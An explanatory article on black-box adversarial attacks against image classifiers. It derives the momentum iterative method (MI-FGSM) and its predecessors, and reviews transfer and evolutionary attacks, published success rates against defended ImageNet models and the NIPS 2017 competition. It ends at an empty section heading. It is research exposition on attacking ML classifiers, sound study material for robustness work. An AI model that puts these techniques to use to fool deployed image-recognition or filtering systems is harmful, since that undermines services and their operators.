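# Momentum-based and evolutionary black-box adversarial attacks, and how they compare in strength

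## What is a black-box attack, and what do the two families assume?

An adversarial attack makes a machine-learning classifier err by slightly changing an input that it had classified correctly. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label, usually with a probability for each possible label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

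Goodfellow and colleagues had the network's parameters and could compute the damaging change directly, so theirs was a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals of the target model, the classifier they want to fool. This is normally the case for anyone attacking a commercial image-recognition service. One family of black-box methods, momentum attacks, computes the change on another model that the attacker controls and assumes it will also fool the target. The other family, evolutionary attacks, sends the target many altered images and uses its answers to breed better ones.

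### A classifier with four pixels

Suppose a classifier sorts four-pixel grey images, where each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, into "ring", "cross" and "bar". For one picture of a ring, the score for "ring" is 2 points ahead of "cross", and "bar" is far behind. Each unit of brightness added to the first pixel cuts the lead over "cross" by 0.2 points, and each unit added to the third cuts it by 0.1. Each unit added to the second pixel widens the lead by 0.5 points, and each unit added to the fourth widens it by 0.1. An attacker who brightens the first pixel by 3 units and darkens the second by 4 reduces the lead by 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 points, which changes the label to "cross".

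An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label, say "bar". The difference matters most when a classifier has many similar labels. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an untargeted attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a photograph collection that usually has a thousand labels, may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The paper therefore also tests an attack that targets the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog might be labelled an aeroplane.

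How big was the change to the ring? Written as a list it is (3, −4, 0, 0), and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes three distances in wide use for measuring it:

- L0 counts the altered pixels: 2.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 4.

The choice of distance determines which changes an attacker may make. Darkening the second pixel alone by 5 also flips the label, with the same L2 length of 5. The L0 distance of this change is 1, but its L∞ distance is 5, so an attacker with an L∞ limit of 4 could not use it. Such a limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Papers state it either on the 0–255 scale or as a fraction of the full range, so a budget of 16 in one paper is about 0.063 in another. None of the three distances measures what a person would notice, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural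 Networks* left finding a better one to later work.

### Three settings under one name

Papers define "black-box" differently. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses the term to mean that the attacker can query the target. A query is one input sent and one answer received. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also includes attacks that never query the target, but notes that another survey puts those in a separate class. This wider definition covers three quite different attackers.

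In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they fully control, and then submits it to the target. The attacker needs no answers from the target but does need a good surrogate. That requires either data resembling the target's training data or a ready-made model that somebody else trained on such data. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that most work on transfer assumes the surrogate's training data closely matches the target's, which is a generous assumption when the target is a private commercial model. Some attacks labelled "transfer" also query the target. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes an early method in which the attacker uses the target to label a training set and then trains the surrogate on those labels. The momentum attacks skip this step and send the target nothing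 while searching for an adversarial example.

A score-based attack needs no surrogate or training data. The attacker must be allowed to send the target many inputs and see the probabilities it returns, which show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Both kinds of access can be hard to get. Ilyas and colleagues report that one service, Clarifai, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Many services also return scores for only a few top labels.

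In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label the model assigns. While the model still classifies the image correctly, every query returns the same label, so the attacker can't tell which changes are bringing the image closer to misclassification. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started with an image that the model already misclassified. For an untargeted attack, they drew random pixel noise until the model gave a wrong label. For a targeted attack, they used any image from the desired class. Their algorithm then moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels, getting closer to the original image when it can do so with a label that still meets the attack's goal.

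Ilyas and colleagues measured how each restriction on feedback affected targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. With all the probabilities, their method succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With only the label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million. These results come from one family of methods, so they don't establish how useful each kind of feedback is in general. A label-only method called SignFlip mostly beat a later attack by Suya and colleagues that used the top label's score.

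### One step or many

The momentum attacks descend from two simpler methods, and both need a gradient. The classifier's loss, J(x, y), is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label y of the image x. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇J(x, y), records for every pixel whether more brightness would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the whole budget at once:

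x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

For the ring, the signs are (+, −, +, −). A budget of 4 gives the change (4, −4, 4, −4), which removes 3.6 points of the lead and flips the label. A budget of 2 removes only 1.8 points, which is not enough to flip it. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes work on real images. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the effect on the score is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of pixels while the largest single change stays at ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values that an attack can change.

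Kurakin and colleagues turned this into a series of small steps in the physical-world paper. They called it the basic iterative method; the usual name now is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM):

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. On the four-pixel classifier, the extra steps don't help because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so recomputing it finds harmful changes that a single step misses.

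Before 2018, this extra strength appeared to make examples transfer less well to other models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained two copies of the network Inception v3 from different random starting points, built examples on one and tested them on the other. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second. For I-FGSM the share was 46%, and for the version aimed at the least likely label it was only 13%. They suggested that many steps overfit the example to the surrogate's particular parameters. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, saw a similar pattern between different architectures, as did Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in a rerun reported in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The table gives the percentage of altered images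 that each model misclassified.

| Experiment | Surrogate → target | FGSM, surrogate | FGSM, target | I-FGSM, surrogate | I-FGSM, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 → second copy | 65 | 52 | 78 | 51 |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | 72.3 | 28.2 | 100.0 | 22.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 99.6 | 36.5 |

The first row counts all the altered images, not just those that fooled the surrogate. On that count, the gap between the two methods shrinks from ten points to one, because I-FGSM had more successes on the surrogate to carry over. In two of the pairings that Dong and colleagues tested, both with Inception v3 as the target, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. In most pairings, though, the attacker had to choose between a method that was strong on the surrogate and one that transferred well. Dong and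 colleagues designed the momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, to avoid that choice.

### Evolutionary search and adversarial training

Evolutionary search needs no gradient. It keeps a set of candidate changes, called the population, and gives each one a fitness score for how well it works as an attack. In an untargeted attack, the fitness can be the probability that the target gives to the true label, where lower is better. The search makes new candidates by combining or randomly altering old ones, and selection keeps the fitter ones for the next round, or generation. Each new candidate requires a query, so a population of 50 over 40 generations uses about 2,000. Suya and colleagues class such methods as gradient-free query attacks. Although the method of Ilyas and colleagues takes its name from "natural evolutionary strategies" and also samples a population of noisy copies of the image,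 it averages their scores into an estimated gradient and then takes signed steps much like those of I-FGSM.

The main defence against both families is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The protection may not extend to kinds of attack that weren't used in training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step examples, its accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but its accuracy against I-FGSM was 23.2%, slightly below the undefended model's 25.9%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) added examples built on other models to the training set, which made the trained model harder to fool, especially with transferred examples.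 Models trained this way became a standard test for momentum attacks.

### What counts as strength

The most common measure is the success rate at a fixed budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines this for an untargeted attack as the share of images the classifier originally labels correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. The transfer rate is the share of examples that already fool one model that also fool another. The other two measures are the number of queries an attack needs and the size of the change it makes.

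A success rate is hard to interpret on its own, because an attacker can usually raise it with a larger budget or more queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, to check that the test itself works. For attacks with no limit on the change, it recommends reporting the size of the change instead of a success rate. Similar success rates can also require very different numbers of queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported rates of 90% and 99.2%, and the lower one took over 200 times as many queries. An attack can also succeed far more often on the surrogate than on the target, as I-FGSM did with rates of 100% and 22.8%. In the 2019 benchmark, which of two defences held up better against the same attack sometimes depended on the budget or the number of iterations, so the benchmark plotted whole curves of success against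 both.

Momentum attacks are transfer attacks. They usually work within an L∞ limit and use no queries in the search, and their success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Most evolutionary attacks are score-based, though a few need only labels. Evolutionary attacks don't need a surrogate, and some work under an L0 limit, which caps the number of pixels changed, to just one in the one-pixel attack. An attacker who has a good surrogate but can't see the target's outputs can therefore use only momentum attacks. Someone who can pay to query a service but has nothing resembling its training data is largely limited to evolutionary attacks.

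## How does the momentum iterative attack work, and how well did it transfer?

Dong and colleagues designed the momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, which bases each step on a running sum of all the gradients so far, whereas I-FGSM uses only the gradient at the current image. They borrowed the idea from numerical optimisation, where momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient descent. The search keeps most of its earlier direction, so a single gradient that points elsewhere doesn't reverse it. Keeping the sum adds almost no computation. In the original experiments, momentum roughly doubled the share of altered images that fooled a model other than the surrogate.

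### The algorithm, line by line

The attacker supplies a surrogate with loss J, an image x with its true label y, a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, which sets how much of the old sum to keep at each step. The attack starts from x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, with a step size of α = ε/T, and repeats two updates T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

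The attack takes T steps of size ε/T, so it can move a pixel by at most its budget of ε and doesn't need the clipping to that budget that Kurakin and colleagues used in I-FGSM. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel by 1.6. The attacker still has to keep every pixel value within the valid range of 0 to 255.

The first update divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the total of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to the sum. Dong and colleagues included the division because they noticed that the gradient's size varied from step to step. Suppose two successive gradients for a pair of pixels are (0.6, 0.4) and (7, −3). Their plain sum is (7.6, −2.6), and the earlier gradient has little effect on it. The L1 norm of (7, −3) is 10, so the division turns it into (0.7, −0.3), and the sum becomes (1.3, 0.1). The attack now brightens the second pixel instead of darkening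 it. According to the paper, any other norm would also work. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because it uses only the signs of one gradient at a time.

The decay factor μ determines how quickly old gradients fade, since a gradient from k steps ago enters the sum with weight μᵏ. With μ = 1, the method adds up all the gradients equally. With μ = 0, it uses only the newest one, and MI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM. Wang and He (2021) point out in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* that it becomes FGSM if the attacker also sets T = 1. Because the three methods are the same algorithm with different settings, differences in their results can be traced to those settings.

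The second update keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum, so every pixel moves by the full α at every step, even when its entry is close to zero.

Each step requires one gradient computation, in which the attacker runs the image through the surrogate and backpropagates from the loss to the pixels. A ten-step attack therefore needs ten gradient computations on the attacker's own machine and no queries to the target model.

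### A worked example

In this example, an image has two pixels, μ = 1, and a budget of ε = 4 is spread over T = 4 steps, so each step moves each pixel by 1. The normalised gradients at the four steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.3). In a real attack, each gradient depends on the earlier steps, so the two methods would soon have different gradients. The example uses the same gradients for both to isolate the effect of summing them.

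| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM, total change | Running sum | MI-FGSM, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (2, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (3, 1) | (1.9, 0.5) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (0.7, −0.3) | (4, 0) | (2.6, 0.2) | (4, 4) |

Both methods brighten the first pixel at every step. I-FGSM alternately brightens and darkens the second pixel, leaving it at its original value. The four gradients for that pixel add up to 0.2, which slightly favours brightening, so MI-FGSM brightens it to the limit. Both changes have an L∞ distance of 4, but the L2 distance is 4 for I-FGSM and about 5.7 for MI-FGSM.

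In this example, momentum changes the outcome only when μ is above 0.75. With μ = 0.5, the running sum for the second pixel is 0.4, then −0.1, 0.35 and −0.125. Its sign alternates just as the gradient's does, so the attack ends at (4, 0), like I-FGSM. In the earlier classifier with four pixels, momentum would make no difference because the gradient never changes.

### Versions for L2 budgets and chosen labels

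The sign step suits an L∞ budget. For an L2 budget, Dong and colleagues keep the same running sum and replace the sign with the direction of the sum:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Each step now has Euclidean length α, so T steps can't take the image further than ε from the original. Pixels with small entries in the sum move only a little. With the worked example's gradients, this attack ends at about (3.8, 1.0), 3.9 units from the start. Without momentum, it would end at about (3.5, 0.3), 3.5 units away, because some of its sideways movement would cancel out.

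For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label y* and moves against the sum to reduce that loss:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y*)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The same substitution works for any attack that takes repeated gradient steps: the accumulated gradient goes where the current gradient used to be.

### Results with one surrogate

To measure transfer, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set that all seven of their models classified correctly. Four of the models had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three, two versions of Inception v3 (ens3 and ens4) and an Inception-ResNet v2, had ensemble adversarial training. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, ten steps and μ = 1.

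The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified when the surrogate was Inception v3. The last column comes from a rerun by Wang and He, who used a different ResNet.

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 | 42.4 |
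| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 | – |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, defended | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM was as strong as I-FGSM on that model and transferred better to Inception v4, where it succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for FGSM. The attacker therefore no longer had to give up strength on the surrogate to get better transfer. When each of the four undefended models served in turn as the surrogate for the other three, MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve pairings and at least doubled I-FGSM's rate in ten of them.

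The choice of surrogate still mattered a lot. Examples built on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v4 on 62.1% of images, 13 points more than those built on Inception v3. Across the twelve pairings, MI-FGSM's success rate ranged from 35.6% to 69.8%. An attacker who can't test on the target doesn't know where in this range an attack will fall.

Momentum raised the attack's success rate against the defended models, but the rate stayed low. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.8% to 15.2% of images. The highest rate from any single surrogate was 26.1%, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and ens3 as the target.

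Later reruns found the same ranking, with slightly lower success rates for momentum. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, also attacked Inception v4 from Inception v3 and measured success rates of 25.7% for FGSM, 20.3% for I-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, got 26.7% for FGSM and 20.7% for I-FGSM. Momentum fell further below the original figures with some other surrogates. Wang and He measured 51.1% from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v4, compared with 62.1% in the original paper. Each group drew its own sample of images. The three reruns check the original result independently, but Kun He is an author of all of them, so they don't count as three separate confirmations.

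### Memory, steps and budget

Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. They tried values of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Against each of the other undefended models, the success rate rose to a peak at around μ = 1 and then fell. Values above 1 give the oldest gradients the most weight. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the final step weights the gradient at the original image 512 times as heavily as the latest one, so the attack mostly repeats its first step.

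They also varied the number of steps from one to ten. With more steps, I-FGSM's success rate on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. An attacker using momentum can thus run enough steps to be sure of fooling the surrogate without lowering the attack's success rate on other models.

In the last test, they attacked ResNet-152 with budgets from 1 to 40, and the iterative methods took one step of size 1 for each unit of budget. The success rates of all three methods rose roughly linearly with the budget, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest. An attacker using momentum could therefore reach a given success rate on the target with a smaller, less visible change. On the surrogate, however, FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets because its single long step overshoots when the gradient changes along the way.

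These results all come from models in use in 2017. The seven networks belong to two related families of convolutional network and were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The attacker therefore had a good surrogate, which a transfer attack needs, because it shared the target's training data and often much of its design. Less similar targets can be harder to fool. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 29.3% of images and ViT-S, a vision transformer, on only 13.1%.

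### Fusing several surrogates

An example that fools several different models at once is more likely to exploit a weakness that they share with the target. An attacker can look for such examples by combining the surrogates into one large model and attacking that. Liu and colleagues had done this in 2016 by averaging the probabilities that the models gave. According to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, it was Dong's team that added two further ways: averaging the models' losses and averaging their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The version with logits computes

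l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + w₂ · l₂(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

where l_k(x) is the list of logits from surrogate k and the weights w are positive or zero and add up to 1. The attacker converts the fused logits into probabilities, takes the loss for the true label and applies MI-FGSM to it without further changes. Every step now needs a gradient through all K surrogates, so ten steps on three surrogates cost about thirty single-model gradient computations. The number of queries is still zero.

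The stage at which an attack averages its surrogate models can matter, as a case with two surrogates, two labels and equal weights shows. Surrogate A still gives the true label a probability of 99%, while surrogate B gives it only 10%. In logits, the true label leads by 4.6 on A and trails by 2.2 on B, so averaging the logits gives it a lead of 1.2, or a probability of 77%. Lowering the true label's logit slightly then raises the fused loss by the same amount on either surrogate. If the attacker averages the two losses instead, the same small change has 90 times as much effect on B as on A, although the attack has already fooled B and needs to make progress on A. Averaging the probabilities also favors B, but by a factor of about nine. Dong and colleagues prefer logits for the more general reason that they preserve finer detail of each model's output.

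Fusing logits gave the highest success rate on the target model in all twelve of their tests. For each test, they held out one of the four undefended models as the target and used one of three attacks to build examples on the other three models. With MI-FGSM and Inception v3 as the target, the rates were 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. Probabilities did better than losses in eleven of the twelve tests, but that order may not hold for targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular label. For those attacks, a team in the 2017 competition described below found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities.

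The next table gives the success rates on each held-out target when the attacker fused the models' logits. The attacker used the other three undefended models and ten steps for each undefended target, and all six other models and twenty steps for each defended one. The last column shows MI-FGSM's best result with a single undefended surrogate.

| Held-out target | FGSM, fused | I-FGSM, fused | MI-FGSM, fused | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate |
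|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 50.6 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 | 26.1 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 | 21.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, defended | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 15.7 |

Using several surrogates improved transfer about as much as momentum did. On three of the four undefended targets, I-FGSM with three fused surrogates came within about two points of MI-FGSM with the best single one. Momentum adds almost no computation, while the two extra models triple it. Doing both added a further 18 to 22 points on all four targets. Fusing surrogates also kept the extra steps from hurting transfer, so I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM to every target in the table.

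In a later test of the same design, *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) reports average success rates on the held-out model of 62.8% for I-FGSM and 84.1% for MI-FGSM. The 21-point gain from momentum matches the average gain in the original experiment, although both rates are about five points higher.

### Defended targets

The results on defended models attracted attention because ensemble adversarial training was then among the strongest defences available for ImageNet. MI-FGSM fooled the three defended models on 7.8% to 15.2% of images with a single Inception v3 surrogate, and on 23.3% to 40.3% with six fused surrogates. Dong and colleagues concluded that these models were also vulnerable to black-box attacks.

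The comparison changes the type of surrogate as well as the number, because the attack on each defended model used the other two defended models as surrogates. For ens3 and ens4, one of these was closely related to the target. A later experiment suggests that the defended surrogates did not account for much of the improvement. In 2021, Wang and colleagues combined only four undefended models and used ten steps instead of twenty, yet still reached success rates of 39.7% on ens3, 35.5% on ens4 and 23.8% on the defended Inception-ResNet v2. Momentum accounted for about half of this success, since I-FGSM reached 19.1%, 16.8% and 10.4% with the same four surrogates. In both experiments, the defended models still classified most of the altered images correctly.

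Other kinds of defence gave similar results. Lin and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on four fused undefended models and tested the images on six defences, most of which filter or alter the input before classifying it. The attack succeeded on 38.9% of images on average. Its success rate ranged from 51.6% against a defence based on JPEG compression to 27.1% against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

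Dong and colleagues report much higher success rates under an L2 budget. With six fused surrogates, the momentum attack fooled the defended models on 56.4% to 66.5% of images and the undefended ones on 81.4% to 89.7%. But the budget was 16√N for an image with N values, which is the length of a change that moves every value by 16. Any change that fits the L∞ budget of 16 also fits this one, and so do many changes that move some pixels much further. Because the L2 budget is larger, the higher rates aren't evidence that the defences are weaker against changes measured in L2.

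Targeted attacks transferred far less well, even with more generous settings. The supplementary experiments used a perturbation budget of 48, three times the usual one, with six fused surrogates and twenty steps. MI-FGSM produced the target label for at least 99.5% of images on the surrogates. It succeeded on 11.4% to 17.6% of images on held-out undefended models, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM, and on fewer than 1% on defended models. The L2 version did slightly better, with up to 21.8% on undefended models and 2.0% on defended ones. Dong and colleagues left targeted attacks on defended models as an open problem.

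### The NIPS 2017 competition

The method became widely known through Google Brain's competition at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS), where Dong's team, TSAIL, won both the untargeted and the targeted attack tracks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules, which suited transfer attacks because teams had to submit programs that altered 5,000 secret images without querying the defences. The organisers set a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images and allowed 500 seconds per batch. They ran every attack against every defence and scored each attack by its success rate.

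For the untargeted track, TSAIL ran ten steps of MI-FGSM against eight surrogate models, fusing their logits. Four of the models had some form of adversarial training. The entry scored 0.782, while the organisers' best baseline, FGSM, scored 0.346. The attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch, or about four seconds per image.

The win is weaker evidence for momentum than it appears. The runner-up among 91 entries, by Sangxia Huang, scored 0.777 with signed steps like those of I-FGSM and no momentum. Huang also fused several surrogates, computed the gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image, and used a classifier's prediction in place of the true label. Huang's attack succeeded on 34.1% of images against the defence that resisted it best, while the corresponding figure for TSAIL was 13.6%. Because the two entries differed in several ways, we can't tell from the competition how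 much momentum contributed, and the controlled experiments with fixed surrogates are better evidence for that.

The 0.782 score is also not a pure transfer rate, because some of the targets were closely related to the surrogates. The organisers included the defended Inception-ResNet v2 as a baseline defence. Its developers released the model after the first round, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which let other teams run white-box attacks on it. TSAIL used it as a surrogate, and the second-placed team in the defence track added random resizing and padding to the same model. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that the winning attack had an average success rate of 66.4% on a smaller group of targets, made up of the three best defences and three official baselines. All three baselines were among TSAIL's surrogates.

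This overlap was even more important in the targeted track. TSAIL modified its update for this track by dividing each gradient by its standard deviation, rounding the running sum to whole numbers and limiting these to between −2 and 2, so each step changed a pixel by zero, one or two units of α. According to the team's account in Kurakin and colleagues' competition report, its targeted examples did not transfer at all. The team therefore directly attacked public models that other entrants were likely to have used. It used two models and forty steps for budgets below 8, and five models and twenty steps for larger ones. This attack scored 0.402, ahead of 0.369 for the runner-up and 0.200 for the best baseline. The score mainly reflects how many teams had built their defences on models that TSAIL could download.

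## Why does momentum help, and is the 2018 attack still strong?

Dong and colleagues gave two possible explanations for their results. One is that the running sum keeps the attack's direction steady, which helps it avoid relying on weaknesses that only the surrogate has. The other is that steadier steps add up to a larger total change within the same L∞ budget, and a larger change fools more models. Later experiments give considerable support to the second explanation, though it can't account for everything. The attack is now much weaker than its successors, many of which still use it as their update rule.

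### Steadier steps

Dong and colleagues measured steadiness by attacking Inception v3 with 1,000 images and comparing the direction of each step with that of the next. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for steps in the same direction, 0 for steps at right angles and −1 for opposite steps. Successive steps were more similar in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. This was almost inevitable, because with μ = 1 each running sum differs from the previous one by only one gradient. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the search, but it doesn't show that steadiness makes the examples transfer.

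Dong and colleagues used an argument about decision boundaries to explain why momentum helps. Networks that learn the same task have similar boundaries around an image, but each may also have small pockets nearby where it gets the label wrong and other networks don't. An attack that follows only the latest gradient can move the image into such a pocket and leave it there, since the surrogate's loss is already high. Momentum keeps a running sum that includes earlier gradients, which can push the image out the other side. Maps that Liu and colleagues drew in 2016 show such pockets, but Dong and colleagues did not track attacks entering or leaving them.

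They also compared building an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, the target to an unseen test case, and transfer to generalisation. On this view, FGSM underfits the surrogate and I-FGSM overfits it. The analogy fits the gains from fusing several surrogates, since more training data also helps a model generalise. It supports momentum less strongly, because a technique that helps models generalise may not help adversarial examples transfer.

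If long attacks overfit, transfer should get worse as the number of steps grows. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked Inception v3 using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM was more stable but also transferred less well in longer runs. The original MI-FGSM experiments had stopped at ten steps, when its success rate was still high. Overfitting would explain these declines, but so would a total change to the image that shrinks as steps are added.

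### A larger change within the same budget

Simple arithmetic connects the steadiness of the steps to the size of the change. Suppose that an attack takes T signed steps of size ε/T, and that c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of steps. For an image with N values, the root-mean-square change per value (RMSE) is the L2 distance divided by √N, and it comes to

RMSE = ε · √((1 + (T − 1) · c) / T)

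If all the steps point in the same direction, c is 1 and every value moves by the full ε. If they are at right angles on average, c is 0, and ten steps with ε = 16 give an RMSE of 5.1. At a fixed number of steps, a steadier attack therefore always makes a larger L2 change, even though the L∞ limit is the same.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) found a large difference in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. With a budget of 16, PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random starting point, generally had an RMSE of around 7. Adding momentum raised it to around 12, or about 70% more. For ten equal steps, the formula would put the average similarity at 0.10 without momentum and 0.51 with it. The formula also suggests why I-FGSM transfers less well in long runs. If the average similarity stays at 0.10, going from two steps to twenty cuts the RMSE from 11.9 to 6.1. Smaller steps are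 probably more similar to each other, so the real drop may be smaller.

Chen and colleagues then ran three experiments to separate the effect of the perturbation's size from that of the method that produced it. They tested seven optimisation methods on four surrogate models and nine target models, always with an L∞ budget of 16.

In the first experiment, they stopped each attack when the surrogate's loss reached the same value. Plain gradient descent transferred better than the momentum version. Variants of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each value separately, transferred best and also made the largest changes. In the second, they added a term that rewarded a larger L2 distance and again stopped at the same loss, which improved transfer for every method. In the third, they stopped each attack at an RMSE of 15, and almost all the methods had nearly the same success rate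 on the targets.

Momentum's advantage largely disappeared in the third experiment, which is the most direct test. However, an RMSE of 15 is close to the maximum of 16, so every method had to push almost every value to its limit. The methods may differ more at the moderate sizes attackers usually use.

The size of the change to the image doesn't fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers well. FGSM's single full-size step makes a larger change, yet Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM transferred better in all twelve pairings of undefended models. Their L2 experiments gave a similar result. With six fused surrogates, a single step of the full permitted length fooled the held-out Inception v3 on 52.7% of images, while ten or more shorter steps with momentum, whose combined change can't be larger, fooled it on 89.7%.

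How much of momentum's gain comes from making a larger change to the image seems to vary with the models. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, FGSM transferred 5 points better than I-FGSM, and MI-FGSM transferred 26 points better. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the corresponding gains were 18 and 21 points. A plausible explanation for both results is that MI-FGSM changes the image nearly as much as FGSM but chooses the direction from many gradients instead of one. If so, the steadier steps cause the larger change, and the two explanations describe the same process. The size of the change still matters for a fair comparison, because some of momentum's gain comes from altering the image more visibly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting L2 distance alongside the L∞ budget.

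### Flat regions of the loss

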